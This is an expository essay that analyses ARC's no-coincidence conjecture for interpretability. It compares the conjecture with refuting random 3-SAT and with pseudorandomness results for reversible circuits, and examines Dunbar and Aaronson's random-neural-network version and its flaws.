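Complexity theorists had already replaced "all" with "most" in another problem, which concerns random 3-SAT formulas (the lists of three-variable clauses described earlier). A random formula with n variables and more than about 5n clauses is almost certainly unsatisfiable. Feige, Kim and Ofek (2006), in *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas*, asked whether most such formulas have short certificates of unsatisfiability that a polynomial-time verifier can check. The verifier must never accept a certificate for a satisfiable formula, but a small share of the unsatisfiable ones may lack a certificate. If every unsatisfiable formula had to have one, the claim would again be NP = coNP.

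This has the same form as ARC's conjecture, with NP and coNP exchanged.

| | No-coincidence conjecture | Refuting random 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Rare property | No hits (a coNP property) | Satisfiable (an NP property) |
| Rule without exceptions | Every circuit with the rare property has a certificate | No formula with the rare property has a certificate |
| Rule for random instances | 99 per cent have no certificate | Almost all have a certificate |
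| Meaning of a certificate | The circuit may have the rare property | The formula does not have the rare property |

In both problems, the aim is to find a set that contains every instance with the rare property and almost no random instances. ARC's set is in NP because it consists of the circuits that have certificates, whereas the 3-SAT set is in coNP because it consists of the formulas that lack certificates.

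Here, changing "all" to "most" makes a proven difference if the formula has enough clauses. Feige and Ofek (2007), in *Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no certificate and refutes most formulas with at least a constant times n^1.5 clauses. Feige and colleagues proved that certificates exist for most formulas with at least a constant times n^1.4 clauses.

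Their certificates combine two limits on how an assignment could satisfy the formula. A satisfied clause has one, two or three true literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). In a random formula, each variable appears about as often negated as not, which limits how many literals any assignment can make true. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the formula limits how many clauses can have exactly one or two true literals. Together, these limits imply that a satisfying assignment must give nearly every clause an odd number of true literals, with at most order n√β exceptions among the βn clauses.

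The other fact is that the clauses in some groups cannot all have an odd number of true literals. For example, "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" differ only in their last literal, which is true in exactly one of them. So if one clause has an odd number of true literals, the other has an even number. Similarly, any group where each variable appears an even number of times and the total number of negations is odd must contain an exception, meaning a clause with an even number of true literals.

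A certificate lists many of these groups. If the groups did not overlap and outnumbered the permitted exceptions, the formula would have to be unsatisfiable. Feige and colleagues allow a limited overlap and list correspondingly more groups. Ignoring constants, a formula with 100,000 variables and 10 million clauses can have at most about a million exceptions. The certificate uses about 10 million groups of about 10 clauses each, and each clause appears in at most about 10 groups, so there must be at least about a million exceptions. These upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate when the number of clauses is about n^1.4, so a large enough constant factor makes the lower bound exceed the upper bound, which proves the formula unsatisfiable.

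Resolution has no short proofs for most formulas of this density, so the fact that one proof system cannot certify typical formulas is poor evidence that no certificates exist. This weakens any argument against ARC's conjecture that relies on a particular proof system.

For formulas with only a constant times n clauses, the precedent is less encouraging. Uriel Feige's *Relations between Average Case Complexity and Approximation Complexity* (2002) explored what follows if no polynomial-time algorithm refutes most of them, however large the constant. As Feige and colleagues summarise it, this assumption implies that some optimisation problems have no polynomial-time method for getting arbitrarily close to the best answer. One such problem is dividing a graph into two equal halves with as few edges as possible between them. Monroe (2025), in *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between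 Theories*, calls the assumption Feige's Hypothesis and describes it as part of a widely held belief that random tautologies are hard to prove. If that belief is right, a task can be infeasible even when an algorithm only has to succeed in most cases.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an unexpected disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. One of its models found the disproof, and OpenAI checked it with Lean, a computer language for verifying proofs. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* describes an algorithm that counts the solutions of a 3-SAT formula in subexponential time. A count of zero proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, and this works for every formula, not just for most. But the algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so it does not settle Feige's Hypothesis. It also does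 not settle P versus NP, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

The difficulty with sparse formulas does not carry over directly to circuits, because satisfiable formulas are not outrageous coincidences by ARC's standard. A random formula with 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, as in the earlier example, is satisfiable with probability at most about 2⁻⁹²⁶. But there are about 2^184,600 such formulas, and setting every variable to true satisfies more than 2^182,000 of them. Many satisfiable formulas may look just like typical unsatisfiable ones, so a verifier that must never certify a satisfiable formula may be unable to certify the typical ones either.

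For circuits at n = 20, the corresponding expected number that have P by chance is 2^−1,326,639. ARC is optimistic because such lucky circuits are so scarce, but random 3-SAT has no similar scarcity at any density. Each added clause multiplies the chance that a given assignment satisfies a random formula by about 7/8, but it multiplies the number of possible formulas by far more. The certificates for dense formulas are therefore evidence that averaging over instances can make a coNP problem much easier, but not that improbable properties always have reasons.

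## Whether random reversible circuits behave like random permutations

The estimate that hardly any circuit has P by chance treats a random reversible circuit as a random permutation. This is not literally true, since at n = 20 ARC's circuits can compute at most 2^186,136 of the roughly 2^(6.75 × 10¹⁹) permutations of the 2⁶⁰ strings. The conjecture depends on how closely random circuits approximate random permutations.

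Mathematicians measure how closely random reversible circuits imitate random permutations in two ways. One is k-wise independence. A distribution of permutations is k-wise independent if, for any k different inputs, the k outputs are equally likely to be any k different strings. It is approximately k-wise independent, with error ε, if the probability of every event involving those k outputs is within ε of its value under exact k-wise independence. This statistical property holds however much computing power an observer has, but the observer sees only k outputs.

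A distribution over permutations is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell its permutations from truly random ones, even when the algorithm chooses the inputs one by one. Gowers conjectured that sufficiently deep random reversible circuits are pseudorandom. According to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026), the conjecture remains wide open, and a proof would imply that P ≠ NP.

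Raising k alone cannot give pseudorandomness, because a circuit of limited size has too little randomness. At n = 20, k outputs of 60 bits each take about 60 × k bits to write down. Circuits with 186,136-bit descriptions therefore cannot spread evenly over all possible sequences of k outputs once k exceeds 3,102.

### Counting hits in pairs

To show that P is rare, we only need to know how random circuits map pairs of inputs. Let X be the number of hits in a random circuit, and suppose first that the circuits are exactly pairwise independent (k = 2). Each of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros is a hit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the mean of X is 2ⁿ.

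The variance of X is the sum of the inputs' separate variances plus a covariance term for each pair of inputs. Each separate variance is below 2⁻ⁿ, so they sum to less than 2ⁿ. The covariance terms are slightly negative because two inputs cannot share an output, so one hit makes another slightly less likely. The variance of X is therefore below 2ⁿ.

Chebyshev's inequality states that a quantity lies at least a distance a from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by a². A circuit with P has X = 0, which is a distance 2ⁿ from the mean, so

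Pr(P) ≤ 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ)² = 2⁻ⁿ.

This is below 1 per cent of circuits from n = 7 onwards, and about one in a million at n = 20. A reader asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC) what share of circuits have P. ARC guessed that the share is exponentially small and suggested a combinatorial proof based on shuffling the inputs to the first layer, which nobody had worked through. The pair count proves the guess for any distribution that is close enough to pairwise independent.

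Random circuits must approximate random permutations very closely, because the errors add up over nearly 2⁴ⁿ ordered pairs of inputs. With error ε, the bound becomes roughly 2⁻ⁿ + 2²ⁿε. An error of 2⁻³ⁿ only doubles the original bound, but an error much above 2⁻²ⁿ makes it useless. At n = 20, an error of one in a billion would be too large for the bound to give any information about P.

### Which circuits the theorems cover

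Gowers proved in 1996 that random reversible circuits become approximately k-wise independent after polynomially many gates. His bound for pairs grows roughly as n⁸, where n is the number of wires. ARC's circuits have only n³ gates, so the bound does not cover them. Later work proved that far fewer gates are enough.

In *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, Gay, He and colleagues (2025) studied brickwork circuits, in which the wires lie in a line and each layer applies random three-bit gates to neighbouring wires in a fixed pattern. They also studied circuits on a square grid, which need fewer layers. In *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits*, Chen, Haah and colleagues (2024) instead applied one gate at a time to three wires picked at random, as Gretta and colleagues had done independently.

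The table writes m for the number of wires, here 3n, and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Theorem | Circuits | Size needed | Error | Precise enough for the pair count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and colleagues | Line | m × k² layers | 2^(−mk) | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Gay and colleagues | Grid | √m × k³ layers | 2^(−√m × k) | No |
| Gretta and colleagues | Random triples | m × k × log(1/ε) gates | Any ε | Yes, with about n² gates |
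| Chen and colleagues | Random triples | m × (mk + log(1/ε)) gates | Any ε, multiplicative | Yes, with about n² gates |

For pairs at n = 20, the line circuits have an error of 2⁻¹²⁰, well below the 2⁻⁶⁰ required by the pair count. The grid circuits have an error of about 2⁻¹⁵, which is too large for the theorem to settle whether P is rare among them. Both results are for large n with unspecified constants, so they do not give a number of gates that is enough at n = 20.

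Multiplicative error is a stricter standard. It requires the probability of every set of k outputs to be within a factor of 1 ± ε of the ideal, so even very unlikely outcomes have nearly the right probability. For the pair count, a multiplicative error of 2⁻ⁿ is more than enough.

Chen and colleagues needed this standard to show that random circuits are incompressible. If k outputs have nearly the right probabilities, no single permutation can arise with probability much above 2^(−mk). There are also relatively few small circuits, so a random circuit is unlikely to compute the same permutation as any of them. Chen and colleagues proved that, for L up to order 2ᵐ, a random circuit with L gates almost always computes a permutation that requires at least about L/(m³ log m) gates.

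This matters for verifiers that accept more circuits than the baseline verifier, which counts only short descriptions of the circuit itself. Suppose a verifier also accepted any circuit that came with a proof that some much smaller circuit computes the same permutation. Incompressibility would keep its false alarms rare, but only for long circuits. With ARC's n³ gates, the bound is less than one gate, so it is trivial.

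Later progress has mostly concerned large k or other kinds of circuit. *Random unitary circuits with constant spectral gap* (Baer and Haah, 2026) proves that each round of a random quantum brickwork circuit removes at least a fixed share of the remaining deviation from randomness, independent of the number of qubits and of k. For reversible circuits on a line, Gay and colleagues had already shown this for any fixed k, including pairs. *(Almost) quadruply optimal unitary designs in 1D* (2026) constructs reversible circuits of constant depth that also mix at a constant rate when applied in random order, but these circuits are specially designed and are not layers of random gates.

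### ARC's own distribution

None of these theorems covers ARC's recipe, which randomly regroups the wires in each of n² layers, but combining two of the results comes close. Chen and colleagues proved a lemma implying that a random walk never mixes more slowly when each step draws from a larger group of permutations. A layer of ARC's gates is a draw from a larger group than any one of its gates, so a layer mixes at least as well as a single gate on a random triple. Gay and colleagues showed that, for pairs, such a gate removes a share of the deviation of order 1/m. Together, these results imply that some constant multiple of n² layers is enough.

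ARC specifies exactly n² layers, but the papers do not work out the constant. The argument is also loose, since it counts a layer of n gates as only one gate.

A direct calculation suggests that n² layers are far more than enough. It tracks the wires on which two inputs differ as they pass through the circuit. If the inputs agree on all three wires of a gate, they still agree afterwards. Otherwise, the gate produces each of the seven possible patterns of difference with equal probability. Two inputs that differ on one wire therefore have a 3/7 chance of differing on exactly one wire after the next layer. When close to half the wires differ, one layer shrinks the deviation from half to about 3/7 of its size. If no other deviation dies out more slowly, the deviation after 400 layers is about 2⁻⁴⁸⁹, which is far below 2⁻⁶⁰, though this is not a proof.

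### Between 2⁻ⁿ and e^(−2ⁿ)

The proved bound is much weaker than the heuristic e^(−2ⁿ). At n = 20, the bound is 2⁻²⁰, while the heuristic gives 2^−1,512,775. Random affine maps show that pairwise independence cannot close this gap. In such a map, each output bit is the XOR of some randomly chosen input bits, possibly flipped. These maps are exactly 3-wise independent. Their hits are the solutions of n linear equations in 2n unknowns, and such a system has no solution with probability about 2⁻ⁿ/2. So the bound of 2⁻ⁿ is within a factor of two of the best that pairwise or even 3-wise independence can give.

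Considering more inputs at once gives a stronger bound. With 4-wise independence, the same argument applied to the fourth power of the distance from the mean gives a bound of about 3 × 2⁻²ⁿ, or one circuit in 370 billion at n = 20. For even k, k-wise independence gives a bound of roughly 2^(−nk/2), ignoring a factor that depends only on k. The theorem of Chen and colleagues lets k grow almost in proportion to n for circuits with n³ gates, which lowers the bound to 2^(−n²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

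The share of circuits with P cannot fall much further, because some circuits have P simply because one bit stays unmixed and comes out negated. When each gate acts on a random triple, many gates miss a given bit, and at n = 20 about one circuit in 2⁵³⁸ has P in this way. For ARC's layered circuits, the figure was one in 2¹⁴¹⁶. The exponent grows as n², so for random triples the upper and lower bounds on the share nearly match. The share is about 2 to the power of minus some multiple of n², up to logarithmic factors, whereas the heuristic has 2ⁿ in place of n².

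The soundness clause requires only that P hold for well under 1 per cent of circuits, so the proved bound is enough. The claim that no large circuit has P by luck needs a bound close to e^(−2ⁿ), because the probability must be small enough to offset the number of circuits. No theorem about k-wise independence can give such a bound, because it would have to separate circuits that have P by luck from those that have it because of their structure, and the fraction of structured ones alone exceeds e^(−2ⁿ).

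### What pseudorandomness would add

Hilton called the rarity of P a very weak consequence of the conjecture that random circuits are pseudorandom, but it does not follow from pseudorandomness in the usual sense. An algorithm that tries polynomially many inputs would almost never find a hit in an ordinary random permutation, so it cannot distinguish one from a permutation chosen at random from those with no hits. A distribution in which P always held could therefore pass every polynomial-time test. The rarity of P does follow from a stronger form of the conjecture that also covers algorithms with time to run the circuit somewhat more than 2ⁿ times. The pair count does not rely on this implication.

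Pseudorandomness matters more for ARC's worry that a clever choice of inputs might find hits quickly enough to make the conjecture trivial. A fixed list of inputs cannot do this, because a single layer of ARC's gates makes the output of any one input exactly uniform. At n = 40, a list of a million inputs therefore contains a hit for at most about one circuit in a million.

A search could also choose each input based on earlier outputs. For circuits with random triples, multiplicative k-wise independence rules out success for adaptive searches of up to k runs, but a polynomial-time verifier can make many more runs than that. If Gowers's conjecture is true, all of these searches fail, since finding a hit would show that the permutation was not random. Even then, the verifier can also read the circuit's gates, and pseudorandomness does not limit what it might learn from them.

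There used to be an indirect argument for Gowers's conjecture. Every efficient attack then known on permutations built from local gates failed once the permutations were 4-wise independent, and in 2004 Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that 4-wise independence is always enough to make such permutations pseudorandom. *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) disproved this by constructing a random step, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, that gives 4-wise independence but not pseudorandomness when repeated. The same is possible for any fixed k in place of 4.

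ARC's layers are local in this sense too, so the theorems in the table are weaker evidence of pseudorandomness than they seemed when Gay and colleagues cited the 2004 conjecture. But the counterexample was built to fail, and circuits of uniformly random gates may still be pseudorandom. Cryptographers continue to rely on this; for example, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues base a proposed method of disguising programs on an assumption that builds on Gowers's conjecture.

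### Distributions that change the question

Drawing circuits differently can make ARC's conjecture trivial or false. The simplest case is circuits made only of Toffoli gates. They fix the all-zeros string, so P never holds. They also fix every string with a single 1, which gives each circuit at least 2n + 1 hits. If the random draw produced only such circuits, a verifier could satisfy both clauses without examining any structure, by rejecting all of them and accepting every circuit that contains any other gate.

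A reader who raised this problem wondered how Gay and colleagues avoid it. Each of their gates flips one bit when a random function of two other bits outputs 1. Half of the sixteen possible functions output 1 when both of those bits are 0, so half of the possible gates change the all-zeros string.

Gates on two wires also make the conjecture trivial, for a different reason. Gay and colleagues note that these gates can produce only affine maps. A verifier could therefore work out the whole map from 3n + 1 runs and solve the linear equations to determine exactly whether there is a hit, without needing a certificate. P is rare here, and there is always a reason when it holds.

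Depth matters as well. In a circuit with just one of ARC's layers, P holds whenever some gate prevents hits by itself, for instance by taking three of the last n wires and changing 000 to 111. At n = 20, about 99 per cent of these circuits have P. The verifier would have to accept them all, so the conjecture as ARC words it would be false. (Ordinary circuits, which collapse to constants, gave ARC's early drafts a similar problem at great depth.)

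Another commenter pointed out that P could hold for exactly 1 per cent of circuits under some distribution. Suppose this distribution gives every circuit with ARC's layout some chance of being drawn. The verifier must accept every circuit with P, and these already make up the full 1 per cent it is allowed to accept, so it cannot accept even one circuit without P. It would have to certify P exactly, which is possible only if NP = coNP. De Bona's wording applies the 99 per cent only to circuits without P, so the verifier can again accept some of them, but P is still too common to be an outrageous coincidence.

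The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that it means natural distributions, such as its own recipe, under which it believes P is exceptionally rare. Hilton added that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if P turned out not to be rare. ARC does not define "natural", but 4-wise independence with a small enough error would be a reasonable minimum. One input is enough to show that Toffoli circuits fail this standard, and two are enough for one-layer circuits. Affine maps fail with four, because the outputs of x, y, z and x XOR y XOR z always XOR to zero. The weighted distribution also fails, since P would be far too common. The counterexample of Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro would pass, so a distribution that meets this standard may still have structure that a verifier could exploit.

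## Whether random neural networks can replace random circuits

ARC states its conjecture for reversible circuits but wants to explain neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore kept the average over random computations but replaced the circuits with wide neural networks whose weights are random. According to an early draft of their paper, *Wide Neural Networks at Initialization can be Random Functions*, if a conjecture of this kind is true, rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpreting networks more feasible; if it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may arise naturally, and we should expect some inside AI models. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether it is true.

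### From one layer to the next

The networks are multilayer perceptrons with random Gaussian weights, like those of Wu and colleagues, and have n inputs and n neurons per layer. A neuron's value here means its weighted sum before the activation function σ. Dunbar and Aaronson choose the variance of the weights so that a neuron's value has variance 1 at every layer. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they fix the inputs and average over the weights.

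Take two inputs, and let k be the correlation between a neuron's values on them. For inputs made of +1s and −1s, k in the first layer is the share of positions where the inputs agree minus the share where they differ. In a very wide network the two values are jointly Gaussian to a good approximation, so k alone determines the correlation in the next layer:

F(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation k. Applying F repeatedly gives the correlation at any depth.

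Expanding σ in Hermite polynomials turns F into a power series,

F(k) = p₀ + p₁k + p₂k² + …,

whose coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The first coefficient, p₀, is the square of σ's mean under a standard Gaussian, divided by E[σ(z)²].

If the mean is zero, p₀ = 0 and every remaining term contains at least one factor of k. F(k) is then closer to 0 than k is whenever 0 < |k| < 1, unless σ is linear, in which case F(k) = k and correlations never change. For nonlinear σ, each layer brings the correlation nearer to 0, and once the correlation is small, each layer multiplies it by about p₁. If the mean is not zero, F(0) is positive, so even uncorrelated inputs become correlated. The correlation then settles at a positive fixed point, which may be 1.

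The theorem therefore states that, for a fixed set of inputs, none of them a multiple of another, the correlations between outputs decay exponentially with depth if and only if σ is nonlinear and has zero mean under a standard Gaussian. Part of this was already known from *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale, 2020), which proved exponential decay for infinitely wide networks with zero-mean activations, and convergence to some fixed point for those with other activations.

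### ReLU and tanh

For ReLU, the map has the closed form

F(k) = [√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k)] / π.

Two inputs that start uncorrelated have correlation 1/π, or about 0.32, after one application of the ReLU correlation map, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. The map's only fixed point is 1, so a deep ReLU network gives nearly the same output, up to scale, on all inputs.

Subtracting ReLU's mean under a standard Gaussian, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, from its output fixes the problem. The correlation then tends to 0, shrinking by about 27 per cent per layer once it is small. The shift has to be exact, because subtracting 0.2 instead moves the correlation's fixed point from 1 to about 0.4 rather than to 0.

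Tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, has zero mean without any shift because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). But it is close to linear near zero, so correlations fall slowly, by about 7 per cent per layer. The table gives results for two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5.

| Activation | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| tanh | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
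| ReLU minus 0.399 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Similar inputs take more layers to separate. With n = 1,000, two inputs that differ in one position have correlation 0.998. For tanh, the gap between the correlation and 1 grows by at most 18 per cent per layer, so reducing the correlation to 0.5 takes at least 34 layers. The number of layers needed grows in proportion to log n, the depth Dunbar and Aaronson later use in their conjecture.

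### How close to independent

The theorem relies on an expansion in powers of 1/n, taken from a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, that drops terms of order 1/n² and smaller. It also treats the depth and the set of inputs as fixed while the width grows. In the draft, Dunbar and Aaronson guessed that the width would probably have to grow exponentially with depth to keep the dropped terms small. If the depth is of order log n, that width is only polynomial in n, but whether a width of n is enough depends on constants they did not work out.

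Other work proves bounds on the error. In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Favaro, Hanin and colleagues proved that, at a fixed depth, the distribution of a single output on a single input differs from a Gaussian by order 1/n, and that this rate cannot be improved. For several inputs together, they proved a bound of order 1/√n and conjectured 1/n. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (2025) proved the conjectured rate under some assumptions. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives bounds that remain usable when depth and width grow together, but leaves the case of several inputs open.

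The closest result to what the conjecture needs is in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers networks of width n whose activation is the sign function, which outputs only +1 or −1. It proves that at a depth of order log n, the final one-bit outputs on k inputs are independent up to an error of about k²/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as no two inputs are equal or opposite. For two inputs and n = 10,000, that is an error of about 4 per cent.

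Random reversible circuits do far better than random neural networks, since their errors can be exponentially small at polynomial size. Dunbar and Aaronson say that networks may need exponential width to match this. The lower bound of Favaro and colleagues shows that a network of fixed depth does need exponential width to be exponentially close to a Gaussian.

These networks are also easy to tell from random functions. Das and colleagues showed that multiplying a network's weight matrices together, ignoring σ, gives a linear function whose correlation with the output falls only exponentially with depth. At a depth of order log n, the correlation is still large enough for a polynomial-time algorithm to detect. In a very wide tanh network with 40 layers, a linear function of the input still accounts for about 6 per cent of the output's variance. Random networks of logarithmic depth therefore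 fail a simple polynomial-time test, whereas Gowers conjectured that deep random reversible circuits pass all such tests.

Learning the rest of the function is harder. Das and colleagues trained networks to imitate random networks with 512 inputs, 50 neurons per layer and up to 20 layers, using 10 million examples for each. The imitations were nearly perfect for shallow targets and no better than guessing for the deepest ones.

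### The network conjecture and its arithmetic

Dunbar and Aaronson's Conjecture 5.1 concerns tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n neurons per hidden layer and a depth of order log n. Its property P is that no input made of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in all n positions. The completeness and soundness clauses are the same as ARC's, with networks in place of circuits. (A verifier can read only finitely many digits of each weight, so a full statement would also have to say how to round them.)

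By analogy with circuits, an input is a hit if all its outputs are negative. The chance that a given input is a hit is exactly 2⁻ⁿ, at any width and depth. Whatever values the last hidden layer takes, each output weights those values with fresh Gaussians and sums them, so it is negative with probability 1/2, independently of the other outputs. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the expected number of hits is exactly 1.

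If networks behaved like random functions, the chance of no hits would be (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), or about 1/e, so about 37 per cent of random networks would have P. The verifier would have to accept all of these, but it is allowed to accept only 1 per cent of random networks, so the conjecture as worded would be false. The same proportions arise in the Alignment Research Center's example of circuits with n untouched bits, where P is also no great coincidence.

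The symmetry of tanh does not solve the conjecture's problem. A tanh network without biases (constants added to the weighted sums) is odd, so reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of every output. The inputs form 2ⁿ⁻¹ opposite pairs, and the output for one member of a pair determines the output for the other. The theorem excludes such pairs. At most one member of a pair can be a hit, so each pair contains a hit with probability 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. If the pairs were independent of each other, the chance of no hits would again be about 1/e.

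### Why nearly every network has the property

The true share of networks with P is much higher than 37 per cent, because hits all depend on the same final layer of weights and so are not independent.

The final layer is an n × n matrix with one row per output, rescaled so that each entry has variance 1. The sum of its rows normally has squared length close to n². If some input is a hit, and h is the vector of values in the last hidden layer on that input, then every row must have a negative component in the direction of h. These components average about −0.8, and they add up instead of cancelling, which raises the squared length of the sum to about 1.64n².

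I call the matrix lopsided if the squared length exceeds 1.3n². A random matrix is lopsided with probability exponentially small in n. If a particular input is a hit, the matrix is lopsided except with exponentially small probability. Since the expected number of hits is 1, the expected number of hits without a lopsided matrix is exponentially small. A random network therefore almost never has any hits, and at n = 1,000 fewer than one in a million does. The average of one hit per network comes from very rare networks that have enormous numbers of them.

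This argument uses only the final layer, so it applies at any depth and with any activation function. Conjecture 5.1 is therefore false as worded because random networks typically have P, which has nothing to do with explanations. Restricting the 99 per cent to networks that lack P, as De Bona did for circuits, would remove the contradiction, but P would still not be a coincidence.

Research on the Ising perceptron confirms the conclusion for a single-layer network. The Ising perceptron problem is to find how many random sign conditions a string of N values, each +1 or −1, can satisfy at once. Each condition fixes the sign of a random weighted sum of the values. Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that solutions disappear above about 0.83N conditions. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) proved that solutions can exist up to that threshold, and *Capacity threshold for the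 Ising perceptron* (2024) proved the matching upper bound, each subject to a numerical condition. The later paper also cites a rigorous upper bound of 0.847N. Conjecture 5.1 imposes n conditions on n values, which exceeds both figures.

### Repairing the conjecture

The natural fix is to impose fewer conditions. Suppose P requires only that no input makes the first n/2 outputs all negative. There are now n/2 conditions on n free values, the same ratio as in ARC's conjecture, where n output bits must be zero and 2n input bits are free. The expected number of inputs that meet all n/2 conditions is 2^(n/2). If networks behaved like random functions, the chance that no input meets them would be about e^(−2^(n/2)). At n = 40 this is 2^−1,512,775, the same as for ARC's circuits at n = 20.

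Some networks would have this P for an obvious reason. If the final-layer weights of one constrained output are the negatives of another's, the two outputs have opposite signs, so they can never both be negative. These networks correspond to the circuits in which one bit passes through unmixed and comes out negated.

A ratio of 1/2 is well below the perceptron threshold, so hits almost always exist in a single-layer network. Deeper networks probably behave similarly, but the pair count that answered the question for reversible circuits does not work for deeper networks. If the last hidden layer's values on two inputs have correlation 0.1, a given output is about 6 per cent more likely to be negative on both than if they were uncorrelated. Over 500 outputs, this multiplies the chance that both inputs are hits by about 3 × 10¹³. At n = 1,000, about one pair of inputs in 1,300 already has a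 correlation above 0.1 before the first layer. Such pairs make the variance of the number of hits so large that Chebyshev's inequality gives no useful bound on the probability that there are no hits.

Constraining far fewer outputs would control the variance. With m constrained outputs, a rough count of pairs gives a chance of no hits of order at most m²/n, which is small if m is well below √n. For instance, if m is about the cube root of n, P becomes rare as n grows. A random search for hits still takes superpolynomial time, because each input is a hit with probability only 2⁻ᵐ.

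But a search that reads the weights could then find hits quickly. The linear function that Das and colleagues describe shows which way each input value tends to push the constrained outputs, so an algorithm can set every input value to push their total down. For a tanh network with a million neurons per layer, 100 layers and 100 constrained outputs, a rough calculation for very wide networks gives this input about a 30 per cent chance of being a hit, against 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a random input. Flipping a few positions gives further, almost independent attempts. A verifier that ran this search and accepted exactly those networks where it failed would satisfy both clauses without any certificate, so the conjecture would be trivially true.

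With half the outputs constrained, the same trick makes each output only slightly more likely to be negative, which is not enough to make hundreds of them negative together. Half is therefore the better choice, although it remains unproved that P is rare among deep random networks and that no cleverer search finds hits quickly. Replacing tanh with the shifted ReLU would also help, because the shifted ReLU is not odd. A single application of it moves the correlation between opposite inputs from −1 to about −0.47, after which the correlation tends to 0, as it does for any other pair of inputs.

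## Why trained networks are not random circuits, and what follows

Randomly drawn weights would almost never give a neural network that does its task well. Training finds such networks by starting from random weights and changing them in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of the network's errors. The networks ARC wants to explain are therefore extremely rare under the kind of distribution its conjecture relies on.

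### What training does to each clause

Dunbar and Aaronson's Conjecture 5.1 replaces the circuits in ARC's conjecture with networks. If the surprising property were good performance, the completeness clause would still apply to trained networks, because it covers every network with the property, however it was produced.

The reason for believing the clause also applies to trained networks. For circuits, ARC compares the chance of having P by luck with the total number of circuits. Training can search for lucky weights, but a count of all possible weight settings already includes any it could find. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters that picks the correct one of ten positions in 95.3 per cent of cases. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, there are 2^13,824 possible settings. The probability that random guessing would do this well on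 5,000 test cases is below 2^−14,490. If networks without relevant structure behave like random guessers, the expected number of settings that succeed by luck is below 2^−660, so even a search through all the settings should not find one.

On 1,000 test cases, the chance of guessing this well is about 2^−2,900, so about 2^10,900 settings of the weights should do this well by luck. By this count, a trained network's low loss on its training set needs an explanation only if that set is large enough relative to the number of weights.

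The soundness clause gives little assurance about trained networks. It allows the verifier to accept 1 per cent of random networks, and networks that perform well make up far less than that, so a verifier could accept every trained network, good or bad, and still satisfy the clause. When it accepts one, we learn at most that the network has some structure that could produce the property.

We might not learn even that from the baseline verifier's rule about short descriptions. The rule would accept any network trained on computer-generated data, provided the time limit is long enough to repeat the training. The network can be described by the training program, the program that generates the data and the random seed, and this description is just as short if the training failed. The rule would even accept an untrained network whose weights came from an ordinary pseudorandom generator with a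 64-bit seed.

If we draw from trained networks instead of random ones, the soundness clause needs a property that is rare among them. Most trained networks perform well, so a verifier for good performance would have to accept most draws, and the conjecture would be false for the same reason as with one-layer circuits.

A certificate may also exist without anyone being able to find it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which the director thinks very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which the director puts at less than even odds. The conjecture concerns only whether explanations exist. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named the search for explanations as a natural candidate for the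 main technical risk.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to build its explanation of a network during training, by recording each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. If the model learned a chemical fact that no human knew, the explanation would come to include it at the same time. ARC does not plan to search a finished network for an explanation, because someone could have disguised the network's workings cryptographically.

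### A version for transformers

A commenter on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post argued that the abstract conjecture should imply the concrete result ARC wants, and sketched a version for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In this version, a computable process generates random text with much less entropy than uniformly random characters, so that there is something to predict. A transformer has the property if its average loss when predicting this text is low. Every transformer with the property must have a certificate of polynomial length, and 99 per cent of transformers must have none.

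The commenter noted that the verifier cannot ignore the certificate and test the transformer on a few inputs, because a few inputs cannot refute a claim about an average. This is right for a fixed list of inputs, since a transformer might do badly on exactly those inputs and well on all others, and the completeness clause requires the verifier to accept such a transformer.

But a certificate that explains nothing can get around this. Suppose the process turns each string of 1,000 random bits into a text, and the verifier has a fixed list of 1,000 such strings. The certificate is also a 1,000-bit string. Wherever it has a 1, the verifier flips that bit in every string on the list. The verifier then generates 1,000 texts from the resulting strings, runs the transformer on them, and accepts if the mean loss is low enough.

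The average of this mean over all possible certificates is exactly the transformer's true average loss, because each string on the list takes every possible value once as the certificate varies. At least one certificate must therefore give a mean no higher than the true average, so every transformer with the property has a certificate.

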